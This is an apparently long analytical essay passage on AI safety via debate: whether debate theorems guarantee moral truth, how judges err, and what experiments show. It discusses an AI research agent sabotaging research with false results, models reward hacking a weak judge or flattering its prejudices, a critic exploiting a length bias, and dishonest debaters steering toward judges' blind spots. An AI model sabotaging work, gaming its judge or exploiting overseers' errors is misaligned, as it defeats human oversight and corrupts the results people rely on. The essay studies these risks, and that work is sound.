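Alice claims in both debates that the answer is yes, and the honest side wins both. When Ruth judges, Alice writes out the answers in Ruth's column. All of them are correct predictions, so even with unlimited computing power Bob has no wrong line to point to. If he picks the third, Ruth confirms it and he loses. When Samuel judges, no correct transcript ends in yes. If Alice writes "yes" on the third line, Bob points to it and Samuel answers no. If she writes "no" there and still ends with yes, Bob points to the last line, which doesn't follow from the others.

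Suppose that Samuel is right, and would be right even if nobody agreed with him. The debate before Ruth has then produced a false verdict, although neither debater cheated and the procedure did not fail. Bob could not have prevented this even if he knew the moral truth, because he would have had to challenge the third line, and Ruth would have ruled against him. The same thing happened to the debater who truthfully counted six primes before a judge who thought that 9 was prime. An honest debater in the theorem is honest about what O will answer, which here is a fact about Ruth. If Ruth is mistaken about promises, predicting her correctly and telling the truth about promises require different moves.

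A real Ruth might change her mind if Bob told her that her rule lets anyone with enough money get out of any promise. In the theorem, the third line queries O on a fixed question, and the answer is yes regardless of what Bob argues. His argument can count only if whoever writes M designs it to take such arguments into account, for example by asking Ruth the question again alongside the best case against her view.

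M can contain steps like that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend their results to cover solutions that people could check by "extremely extensive human reflection". If M described such reflection well, its output and the debate's would both be closer to Ruth's reflective answer. But somebody has to write down in advance how the reflection goes, and whatever answer Ruth reached at the end would still count as correct under the theorem.

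### Factual questions depend on the judge too

One objection is that the reduction argument proves too much, because it applies to medical questions as well as to the disputed question about promises. Two judges who disagree about a drug will also reach opposite verdicts, with the honest side winning both times, yet nobody concludes that debate is useless for medicine.

The objection is right about the logic. Theorem 5.3 guarantees no more about drugs than about promises, and in both cases truth requires the extra premise about M(x, O). But the cases differ in the evidence anyone could offer for that premise. If two judges disagree about whether a drug lowers blood pressure, researchers can run a trial whose result doesn't depend on what either judge thinks. If a thermometer reads high, comparing it with others will reveal the error. Because answers to questions like these can be checked,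 a judge's record on them is evidence about how far to trust her next answer. Ruth and Samuel can offer each other examples and principles, but these are further moral judgements, and no instrument can measure which of them is right.

The contrast is only partial, because trust in a trial also rests on judgements, such as which methods are sound, and some moral judgements are firm enough to test a judge with. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gave the example of two résumés that are identical except that one has a white-sounding name and the other a black-sounding one. We may not know whether the applicant deserves the job, but the answer shouldn't depend on the name, so a judge who treats the two résumés differently has made a mistake. Such tests can catch a biased judge, but they don't help with Maya's promise,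 because Ruth and Samuel could both pass them.

### If moral truth depends on an ideal judge

One could also object to the fourth step, which assumes that moral truth does not depend on the judge. Some philosophers think it depends on how people would respond under the right conditions. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) discusses theories that analyse value as a disposition to take a favourable attitude towards something under suitable conditions. If a theory of this kind is true, asking a judge about a promise might be more like asking the traveller about her holiday, because the judge's response would be part of what makes the answer correct.

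Roderick Firth gave a well-known version in his 1952 article "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". On his account, calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly. The observer has no personal stake, feels no passion that could distort the reaction, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because including them would make the definition circular.

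Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of his part of the 1989 exchange, defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He calls the theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes. But he denies that it makes whatever we think about value automatically true, since our conditions can be far from ideal when we think it.

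John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium describes how to justify moral views but does not define what makes them true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the method begins with considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and don't stand to gain from the result. They then look for principles that fit these judgements and revise both until the two agree. In the "wide" version, which most defenders prefer, they also consider every plausible rival principle and the arguments for it. Rawls said the method does not presuppose objective moral truths, although some other defenders treat its results as evidence of them.

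If Firth or Lewis is right, a debate that was faithful to an ideal judge would also be faithful to the moral truth. However, Theorem 5.3 requires only that O give one answer to each question, so the judge need not be ideal and can even be ignorant, frightened or bribed. The theorem holds even if O inconsistently excuses Maya and condemns a man in exactly her position, because O is still a function.

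In practice, debate can partly idealise the judge. The debaters can supply facts she lacks, as they did with the passport, which brings her slightly closer to Firth's all-knowing observer. The people who run the debate can choose raters with no stake in the outcome and give them plenty of time, which meets much of Rawls's standard for a considered judgement. But the theorem holds whether or not the debate is run this way.

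Giving the judge extra time to reflect may not be enough, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found that the order and framing of moral cases influenced professional philosophers' judgements. Neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect.

Reflective equilibrium also differs from the oracle model in allowing judgements to be revised. For Rawls, judgements support principles, but a principle can also lead someone to give up a judgement, so even firm convictions are only "provisional fixed points". In Theorem 5.3, the leaf judgements are fixed. If they imply a monstrous verdict, that verdict is the correct output, and nobody checks which leaf judgement was wrong unless M includes a step for doing so.

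Ideal conditions might also fail to make Ruth and Samuel agree. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan, 2012) describes this as a recurring problem for dispositional theories. If something is a value because of how we are disposed to respond to it, it is unclear what counts as a value when our dispositions differ. One could reply that moral truth varies from person to person. Both verdicts about Maya could then be true, and the fourth step of the reduction argument would fail. But Ruth's verdict would be true only relative to the standards she would hold under ideal conditions, and Samuel would have no obvious reason to act on it.

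Theorem 5.3 would guarantee moral truth with no further premise about the judge only if a much cruder theory were correct, on which the judge's leaf judgements are true because she makes them. Lewis explicitly rejects the idea that our opinions about value are automatically true. Even on the crude theory, M would have to combine the judgements correctly.

### Reliable answers to simple questions

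A more practical objection is that the extra premise may often be true. People who disagree bitterly about capital punishment still agree that it is wrong to amuse a crowd by punishing someone known to be innocent. If debates about hard moral questions end in questions as easy as that one, the judge may be right about nearly all of them, and a faithful debate would then make her verdict on the hard question reliable too.

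This is the most promising way to get from faithfulness to truth, and the reduction argument doesn't rule it out. It replaces the missing premise with two others, that judges are right about the leaves and that M combines their answers correctly. These are claims about human judges and the structure of morality. People can support them with evidence and argument, but the theorems on debate don't establish either.

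Maya's case shows that people can disagree about a simple question. Anyone can understand the third question in the table and answer it quickly without expertise, yet Ruth and Samuel disagree about the answer. Breaking up a question helps when it is hard because it is long, but may only isolate the disagreement when people differ over how to weigh one consideration against another.

People are sometimes surer about broad questions than narrow ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Rawls thought that we have considered judgements at every level of generality, and his own convictions included broad ones, such as opposition to religious intolerance. Someone may be more certain that religious intolerance is unjust than of any argument for that view. Suppose a debate derived the opposite conclusion from twenty leaf judgements, all of which had to be right. If each independently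 had a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty were right would be about 54%. A person who was very confident that intolerance is unjust could sensibly reject the verdict and look for the mistaken leaf judgement.

### A safety case that leaves values out

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, includes the missing premise in an explicit argument. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. The paper outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it, where the main worry is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate. One of the argument's four key claims is that when the agent plays the debate game nearly as well as possible,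 only a small fraction of its answers are wrong.

Nobody can check most of those answers directly, so the researchers compare the debate with a reference process, which they also call M. Their M includes the judges as well as the instructions, so it corresponds to M(x, O) above. It generates every possible argument and counterargument and asks a human judge, or a model that simulates one, to decide every path through the resulting tree. The claim about wrong answers then splits in two:

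- the trained system's outputs are the same as slightly perturbed outputs of M
- for most tasks, all slightly perturbed outputs of M are true.

The debate theorems are the right kind of evidence for the first half, where the researchers want a proof that the debate protocol approximates M. They don't expect to prove the second half, and suggest supporting it with theoretical arguments about the structure of debate and experiments on human judges. The second half also requires that small changes in the inputs to M don't change its output, and the researchers leave the space for evidence on this point blank.

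They see two problems with the structure of M. Some truths may be knowable only from long experience with many cases, so nobody can defend them step by step. Some false claims may also survive because a debater can use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and judges who see only the final small questions won't notice. In Maya's case, a judge might agree that Tom would be no "worse off", meaning that he would lose no money. Asked separately whether leaving someone no worse off excuses a broken promise, the judge might agree again, this time taking "worse off" to cover hurt feelings and lost trust. Both answers are reasonable, but together they don't show that Maya is excused.

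The human input also requires assurance that the judges' answers don't depart too far from reality, and that the simulated judges don't depart too far from the human ones. The researchers expect random mistakes to average out over training, so they worry mainly about systematic error. In mathematics, researchers can compare people's judgements with known answers, although success there may not carry over to other subjects. Where there are no known answers, they can look for known biases and ask whether the judgements seem roughly reasonable. The researchers expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

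The sketch makes this easier by restricting the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, such as how a piece of software should store context for later use. It excludes questions "that involve (some notion of) value judgements". The researchers think moral and emotional biases are probably less common in AI research, although they still expect errors of reasoning.

Extending the safety case to the rent cap would require little change to its first half, because a proof that debate reproduces M does not depend on what the judges' questions are about. The second half would need a new account of what "true" means. It is clear enough what it would mean for a judge to be wrong about software, but less clear for a rent cap. If the developer means the independent truth, nobody knows how to put a limit on the judges' errors. If the developer means the judges' reflective answer,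 the safety case needs evidence that M comes close to what they would conclude after ideal reflection.

Values may also be hard to keep out of AI research. Someone who studies how to make models less harmful has to decide which outputs count as harmful, and that is partly a moral question. UK AISI's online version of the sketch lists a related open problem: how far honest answers to questions lead to aligned actions when a system does alignment research.

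### What Irving and Askell want debate to aim at

If the theorems are about the implied answer, it matters whether the people who developed debate wanted that answer. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell distinguish actions that people consider good from actions that are good in some objective and universal sense, and they take no position on whether any actions are good in the second sense. They set the independent truth aside and aim for what people consider good because, they write, objective good is "not yet available as a target for AI training".

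Researchers don't want people's first reactions, because direct answers suffer from bias, missing knowledge and limited reasoning. The answers can also depend on the community and on how the question is asked. In a trust game, for example, one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. In one community, it may be correct to return at least half. Researchers could learn this by asking earlier players how much someone should return, but they might get a different figure by asking how much people usually return.

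Irving and Askell are aiming for the answer that a person would give if she knew about her biases, had access to all the knowledge in the world and could think for as long as she liked. They call this reflective equilibrium, though it is arguably closer to Firth's ideal observer than to Rawls's method, since it says more about the thinker's situation than about fitting principles to judgements. In the terms used here, it is the reflective answer. So when they hypothesise that optimal play in debate leads to "true, useful answers", "true" can't mean objectively true if the question is about values.

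They have doubts about this target too, saying it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. They quote the economist Robert Sugden, who rejects the picture of a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside "an error-prone psychological shell". If he is right, removing someone's errors may not uncover a settled set of values. They also expect some disagreements between people and between cultures to survive reflection.

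In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving described debate as a way to compress very long human thought into something that machine learning can use. He said that schemes of this kind are both algorithms and definitions of what it means to simulate long thought. If debate defines the reflective answer, the gap between that answer and the implied one disappears, but only by stipulation. Ruth could still ask whether she would accept the verdict about Maya after another year of thinking, and she couldn't find out from the definition. Irving himself did not close the gap this way. He said that whether debate achieves reflective equilibrium is a complicated question, both empirical and theoretical.

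He also said he would not trust reflective equilibrium "applied incautiously". His example was reflection that ended by recommending that humanity lock in its present values because they are so good. He hoped a well-designed debate would instead conclude that the question was too dangerous to decide. This could mean he would hold even ideal reflection to some further moral standard. A simpler explanation is that any reflection people can carry out begins with flawed judges, and thinking for longer may not remove the flaws.

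## When the judge is wrong and there is no answer key

Calling a judge flawed requires a standard other than her own verdict. If she says 9 is prime, arithmetic shows she is mistaken. The oracle model provides no such standard for questions about rent control or a broken promise, so anyone who says she is mistaken about these has to name the standard they are using.

### Random error, systematic error and bias

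Random error changes from one occasion to the next. Suppose a rater reads the same tenancy dispute on five different days, with no memory of the earlier readings, and each time has an 80% chance of siding with the tenant. The majority of her five verdicts will favour the tenant about 94% of the time. If the tenant is in the right, using the majority verdict cuts her error rate from 20% to about 6%.

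Repeating a judgment doesn't remove systematic error. If the rater keeps misreading a clause and the landlord should have won, the same five readings produce the wrong verdict 94% of the time. A bias is a systematic error in which a feature that shouldn't matter, such as the length of an argument or the name on an application, pushes verdicts in the same direction across many questions.

Theorists can allow for random error by modeling the human judge as an oracle H that takes a question and returns a probability for each answer. If the right answer is the one she gives most often, random errors can be defined without an answer key, as departures from her usual answer. But a systematic error is her usual answer, so this definition counts it as right.

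Systematic error therefore makes sense only relative to a second standard. Take Ruth, who thinks that Maya may break her promise because Tom would be no worse off. She is in error:

- by the standard of her own longer reflection, if she would change her mind after a week of reading and argument
- by the standard of other judges, if most of a panel would reject her answer
- by the standard of independent truth, if breaking the promise is wrong whatever anyone thinks.

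These standards can disagree. Ruth might stand by her answer after the week while eighty of a hundred panellists reject it, and the eighty might be wrong. With enough time and money, researchers can find out what she would think later and what the panel thinks now, but not whether her answer is right regardless of what anyone thinks.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on the limits of human supervision, lists "moral blind spots" among the sources of systematic error, along with limited attention and flawed reasoning. It assumes that people could in theory learn how good an AI system's outputs are, for example by seeing clearly good or bad consequences, even if they can't tell at first. That assumption fits a computer program that crashes or a rent cap that leaves a city with no rented housing. It doesn't fit a dispute over how much a tenant's security should count against a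 landlord's freedom, because two people can agree about every consequence of a rent cap and still disagree about how to weigh the two.

Comparing a judge with other judges is an imperfect check even when a question has a right answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, panels of seven AI judges discussed factual questions after reading a debate. When all seven were copies of one model, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, those rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. Similar judges can agree because they share an error, and discussion may then persuade the few who were right to change their answers.

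### Letting the critic overrule the judge

In May 2025, researchers at UK AISI proposed a form of debate for judges who make systematic errors in unknown places. It rests on an assumption about the human H, which they call G:

for a random question x from μ, the chance that H is wrong about x is at most ε

μ is a probability distribution over questions, and ε is a small number such as 0.05. We can't tell from G which questions H gets wrong.

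Alice argues for a claim, and Bob tries to stop her from establishing it. The debate runs as usual, with one addition:

1. Bob chooses a rule R that marks some questions as ones on which he rejects the judge's answer.
2. R may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ.
3. When the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her claim survives errors on an ε-fraction of queries, wherever Bob places them. This helps if G is true, because one of the rules Bob can choose marks exactly the questions that H gets wrong, and he could then fill in the right answers. If Alice can beat everything Bob might do, she can beat this too, so her claim would also win before a judge who made no errors.

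Alice can lose while defending a true claim if changing a few answers would make the claim false. Suppose μ covers only the 1,000 households affected by the rent cap and ε is 5%, so Bob can overturn 50 answers. If the cap needs only a majority and the rater approved 800, Bob can't change the result. But if the cap must treat nobody unfairly, he needs to overturn only one answer, so Alice loses even if the rater approved all 1,000.

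Maya's case is worse for Alice because Ruth's verdict depends on the one question she and Samuel disagree about. If Bob can mark that question, Alice can't establish that Maya may break the promise. She also can't establish the opposite if she argues it before Samuel. In this protocol, a loss for Alice means only that her claim has no sufficiently robust argument, not that the opposite claim is true. That seems reasonable for a moral question that depends entirely on one contested judgement, but it doesn't help a council that has to vote on Thursday.

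R has to cover every question the judge might face, so it is far too large to write down. The researchers suggest saving a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the main question. The other parties can ask Cliff whether he would overrule the judge on a particular query, resetting him after each answer. Asking Cliff random questions drawn from μ shows whether he overrules the judge too often. The researchers concede that Cliff might need to have worked out a great deal in advance.

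A deeper difficulty is the choice of μ. It could describe the questions people normally answer or the questions on which trained debaters end their debates. These may be very different, because debaters might steer towards strange questions that people rarely meet, and most of those could fall within the small fraction that people get wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then not prevent wrong judgments in debates.

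An ordinary μ can also make Bob too strong. In the comments on the proposal, a reader imagined replacing the human with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop. Although this oracle is never wrong, Bob could reject every answer relevant to the program under debate, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs. Likewise, in the rent cap debate, if μ covers a million equally likely questions from people's ordinary lives, an ε of 5% lets Bob overturn 50,000 answers. That is enough to include all 1,000 households, so Alice would lose however good the cap was.

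The same reader asked how anybody could check ε experimentally when many important questions have no true answers to compare with people's. One of the researchers replied that in some cases people can get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on larger, more expert teams with more time. If they also know μ, the comparison tells them something about ε. Otherwise, developers could choose a task they want done, raise ε until the system stops making progress on it, and then lower ε a little. The researcher admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

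The second reply sets ε by how much distrust the developer can tolerate, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong. It is also hard to apply to ethics, where the only visible progress may be that the system keeps returning verdicts. The first reply is better, but it changes what ε measures. If a team of philosophers spends a month on a sample of a rater's moral judgements and rejects 4% of them, then ε is about 4% relative to that team. The protocol would protect the debate against errors the team would recognise, but G would still be an assumption about any errors the team shares with the rater.

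### A human verifier with two error rates

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, treat human error differently. In their model, a claim is true or false independently of the person judging it, who may make mistakes when checking it. One AI system defends the claim without an opposing debater, and the person tests it with a series of small checks, rejecting it as soon as one fails.

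The model has two main error rates. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The second is the chance that the person carries out a check wrongly, which is at most 1 − c. If we assume the worst, that a botched check always passes, the chance of a false claim passing one check is at most

p = (1 − c) + c·q

If the rates are the same for every check, the chance of a false claim passing n checks is at most pⁿ. The person accepts the claim once pⁿ falls below a chosen limit δ, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, however the AI system adapts its answers. A true claim can fail because the AI system may answer a fair question inadequately or the person may make a mistake. If the system answers adequately with probability at least a, a true claim passes all n checks with probability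 at least (a·c)ⁿ.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person checking a product of two matrices. A known shortcut tests the product against a random list of numbers and accepts a wrong product at most half the time, so q is 0.5. They assume that the person performs each short test correctly about 99% of the time and that the AI system responds adequately 99% of the time. Five short tests then accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91.1% of the time. Multiplying the matrices in full with the same total effort gives 6.2% and 93.8%. If the limit on false acceptances is 5%, only the short tests meet it. Zhang and colleagues assumed the human reliability figures behind these results and did not measure them.

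For matrices, a theorem gives q, the chance that a false claim passes one check. For a moral claim, someone would have to know how often a check catches a false one, which is possible once people have agreed on a rule. Suppose the claim is that a rent cap treats none of 1,000 households unfairly. If it is false, checking a random household exposes it with probability at least 1 in 1,000, so q is at most 0.999. Even a rater who never erred would need 2,995 random checks to guarantee a risk below 5%, so checking all 1,000 households once would be quicker.

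But if the claim is that the cap is just, there is no agreed list. A cap might pass every household check and still be unjust because the council had promised landlords not to introduce one, or because it favours present tenants over people who have not yet moved to the city. Without an account of what would make the cap unjust, nobody can show that q is below 1. If q is 1, p is also 1, and passing even a thousand checks provides no evidence.

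The other rate is easier to estimate, at least in part. Researchers can check a rater's reading of a household's income against records. To check her judgment that the rent is fair, they would have to define a correct answer, for example as the one she gives after an hour's thought. They could then ask her again about a sample of 300 households. If she stood by 276 answers, c would be about 0.92 by that standard. The guarantee for a true claim that had to pass twenty such checks would then be only 19%, even with a perfect AI system.

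That estimate would not satisfy the theorem, though, because it is an average over a sample. The theorem requires a bound that holds after every possible conversation, including ones the AI system has steered towards the rater's weak points. Zhang and colleagues also restrict their model to statements with a definite truth value, so neither rate has a meaning if there is no fact about whether the cap is just.

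### Experiments with an answer key

In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They asked whether a debater could change the judge's mind if the opponent opened with a falsehood the judge already believed. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges, giving better judges more weight, training judges, and finding out which questions people judge badly and avoiding them.

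In psychological tests of belief bias, logic provides the answer key. This is useful for ethics because a moral argument can be invalid whether or not its conclusion is true. For example, if everything good for tenants is fair and rent caps are fair, it doesn't follow that rent caps are good for tenants. A supporter of rent caps who calls this argument valid has made a mistake, and we can say so without knowing whether rent caps are fair. However, such tests check only the logic of a debate. Someone who rejects a valid argument because its conclusion seems monstrous may be right to do so, since one of its premises could be false.

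Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied the related tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. They began with data from a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 human turns, against 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one, and people did best when they asked the model nothing. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered what they knew and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy works well when the model is usually right, but people who follow it aren't overseeing the model.

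In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave an initial opinion, saw an answer from GPT-4 that they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received research advice from the same model. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, participants with advice 73% and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than someone who copied the model. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI.

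The answer key came from experts in each field. Without it, the results would have looked like a success, because diligent people checked an AI system's answers and grew more confident in them. The experiment didn't test a full debate, and Recchia and colleagues say their results are little evidence of how well better methods might work. But the results should worry anyone who plans to check a judge's first answer against the one she reaches after longer reflection. If she has already seen the AI system's view on a moral question, another week of reading may only make her more confident in it.

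Debate has done better with judges who hold strong beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims were true. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 sessions with a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics could have been due to chance.

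COVID-19 was as politically charged as many moral questions, so the experiment shows that people with strong feelings can still change their minds. The experiment's answer key was a set of expert labels based on journal articles. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. In a debate about whether vaccination should be compulsory, researchers could count how many people changed sides, but without an answer key they couldn't tell which of them had moved to the right answer.

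Debate can instead push AI judges further toward what they already believe. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested AI judges instructed to hold either a true or a false general belief about a scientific topic. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate raised accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with the true belief and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with the false one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, debate raised the accuracy of judges with the false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%. If a developer replaces human raters with simulated ones on moral questions, debate may therefore entrench the simulated raters' initial views, with no answer key to reveal this.

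### Using debate to reward stronger models

Because debate is meant to supply a training signal, it also matters whether the judge rewards the right outputs. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using five pairs of AI models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic (the same model in another role) agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer.

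Elasky and colleagues scored judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approved everything would do badly. Adding a critic raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of the five critic-judge pairs, although one of those gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no difference in the other two. Where the critic helped, the gain came mostly from its opening statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the two unsuccessful pairs, judges tended to summarise the objections without checking them.

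The answer keys were test suites for the programs and hidden solutions for the puzzles. Elasky and colleagues hope the method will carry over to tasks that are harder to verify, but they say they haven't shown this. One of their conditions could carry over to ethics, since researchers can read a judge's reasoning and see whether it examined an objection or just repeated it. The other requires knowing that the critic is right more often than the judge. If the judge's own answers define what is right, no critic can meet that condition.

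Training makes a judge's systematic errors more dangerous, because the trained system learns to exploit them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker model as its judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval rose throughout training while accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7%, about two percentage points above the peak without one, and stayed there. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, not for training.

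Kenton and colleagues include "subjective value judgments" among the tasks they would like to use debate for. They explain that a stable peak in accuracy is especially important for these tasks because, without true answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and so can't stop in time. The developer sees only the judge's approval rising, which on a moral question could mean either that the model's arguments are getting better or that it has learned to flatter the judge's prejudices.

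The critic also needed a length limit. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by capping its objections at 150 words, which made them somewhat less clear. Unusually, we can recognise the judge's error without an answer key, because hardly anyone thinks padding improves an argument, whether the question is mathematical or ethical.

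### Tests that need no answer key

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They say they couldn't compute the judge's accuracy, so they measured persuasiveness instead. AI debaters won more often when they defended positions they had favoured beforehand, although in a separate comparison their arguments for the opposite positions were rated higher in quality. These results describe the debaters but don't show whether the judge reached good verdicts. Three other kinds of test come closer to measuring that.

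One test is to compare short debates with long deliberation. Researchers could select 300 policy questions and have one group of people judge a short debate on each. Each question would also go to two separate groups, which would deliberate for several days with access to experts and documents. Given the experience of Recchia and colleagues, these groups should not see the AI system's answers first. How often the two groups agree limits how well a debate can be expected to predict the result of either deliberation. If two deliberations agree on 85% of the questions, first reactions match a deliberation on 70%, and debates match it on 84%, then a debate predicts a long deliberation about as well as another long deliberation does.

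That result would be good evidence that debates match what people conclude when they take their time, but it would not show that those people were right. It is the nearest thing to a measurement of the reflective answer, although several days fall far short of ideal reflection. The same method can estimate ε relative to longer deliberation. If researchers draw 300 leaf judgements at random and longer deliberation overturns none of them, they can be 95% confident that it would overturn fewer than 1% of such judgements. They would have to sample from the questions that trained debaters actually reach, and sample again as training changes those questions.

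In a consistency test, a judge answers the same question posed in different ways. Examples include showing her Irving's pair of résumés, identical except for the applicant's name, rewording a question, swapping the order of the speakers, or exchanging the roles of two people in a dispute when nothing morally relevant distinguishes them. If two yes-or-no questions must have the same right answer and the judge answers them differently, one of her answers is wrong, even if nobody knows which. So if she contradicts herself on 20% of such pairs, at least 10% of her answers to them are wrong. Of the three tests, only this one can prove a judge mistaken whatever the standard of correctness, including independent truth.

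Researchers also need to ask the identical question twice, to separate random error from the effect of the wording. If a judge reverses herself on 5% of identical pairs and 15% of reworded ones, the rewording probably caused the extra ten percentage points. Carro and colleagues used rewording to filter their 300 scenarios, and discarded 155 because at least one of four AI models changed its position. They also found that when debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. UK AISI proposes similar tests with people, to see whether small changes to the inputs of an oversight method greatly change its results.

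Passing a consistency test proves much less than failing one, since Ruth and Samuel could both pass. Whether two cases are equivalent can also be a moral question. Some people think letting someone die is as bad as killing, and would call a judge inconsistent for treating them differently, while others would say the judge had noticed a difference that matters.

The last kind of test measures biases that judges reject. Before the experiment, researchers ask judges whether a feature such as a tenant's accent or the length of an argument should affect their verdicts. They then vary that feature at random and measure its effect without debate and with debates of increasing length, much as Irving and colleagues suggested. Suppose every judge says an accent should make no difference, but it lowers a tenant's chance of winning by twelve percentage points without debate and by three points after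 a three-step debate. The debate has then brought their verdicts closer to a standard they already held.

This would establish an improvement by the judges' own standards, without anyone having to settle what justice requires. The result would cover only the features that researchers thought to vary, and a debate that reduced one bias might increase another. The method also depends on judges regarding the bias as an error. Most people would reject a preference for tenants with a certain accent, but many would defend a preference for lifelong residents of the city. Researchers can measure how much that preference affects verdicts, but they can't call it an error if the judges don't.

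## When judges disagree or no answer is determinate

Many people would defend a preference for lifelong residents, and many others would call it unjust. An oracle that gives one fixed answer to each question can represent either group's view but not the disagreement between them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore give a second version of doubly-efficient debate, in which the oracle O answers each query with the view of a randomly drawn person. If 70% of people think a lease clause is fair, O returns yes with probability 0.7. Developers already treat human ratings this way when they train language models on people's comparisons of two outputs.

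### Forecasting a split vote

Chance gives a dishonest debater a new way to cheat. In 2018, Irving and colleagues pointed out that if every step of a process is partly random, Alice could choose the random outcomes to suit herself. Each step would look plausible, like a single six from a fair die, but the whole would be as unlikely as fifty sixes in a row. They left the problem open. The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues solves it by having the debaters produce the randomness together. At each step of the instructions M:

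1. Alice states a probability p that the step comes out as yes. If the step is a query to O, p is her forecast of the share of people who would answer yes.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
3. If the result is at most p, they record a yes. Otherwise they record a no.
4. Bob may stop the debate and object to p. The verifier then puts the query to many people. Alice wins if the share who answer yes is close enough to p, and Bob wins if it isn't.

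If Bob never objects, the last recorded answer is the verdict. Suppose Alice states 0.75 and the two debaters' numbers are 0.62 and 0.71. They add up to 1.33, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.33, which is below 0.75, so the answer is yes. As long as one debater's number is truly random, the result is also random and the other debater can't control it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the caffeine review. Alice leaves out a trial because of a methodological flaw, and states a 3/4 probability that a person would agree the flaw is there. Bob objects, and the question goes to human raters. If the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4, Alice wins.

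The protocol rewards Alice for predicting how people divide, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement. If three-quarters of the raters see a flaw in the trial because they all misunderstand the same statistical method, she wins by predicting that proportion. If Bob doesn't object, the random draw excludes the trial from about three-quarters of reviews and includes it in the rest.

The same happens with Maya's promise to help Tom move house. Suppose 60% of people agree with Ruth that Maya may break it and 40% agree with Samuel that she may not. Even if Alice were certain that Samuel is right, she would have to state 0.6. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that debaters could state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. That number would measure confidence in the point itself, whereas Alice's 0.6 predicts the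 share of people who would agree with Ruth in a survey.

The forecast also depends on the population O draws from. If 80% of tenants and 20% of landlords would call a clause fair, the correct forecast is 0.5 for a population with equal numbers of each, and 0.74 for one with nine tenants to every landlord. The theorem takes the population as given, so the people who run the debate have to decide whose opinions count.

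### How accurate the forecasts must be

Small errors in Alice's forecasts can add up. If M has T steps, an error of about 1/T at each of them may be enough to change the final result completely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require M to be K-Lipschitz, which limits how strongly its output can react. If O′ is any other oracle, then

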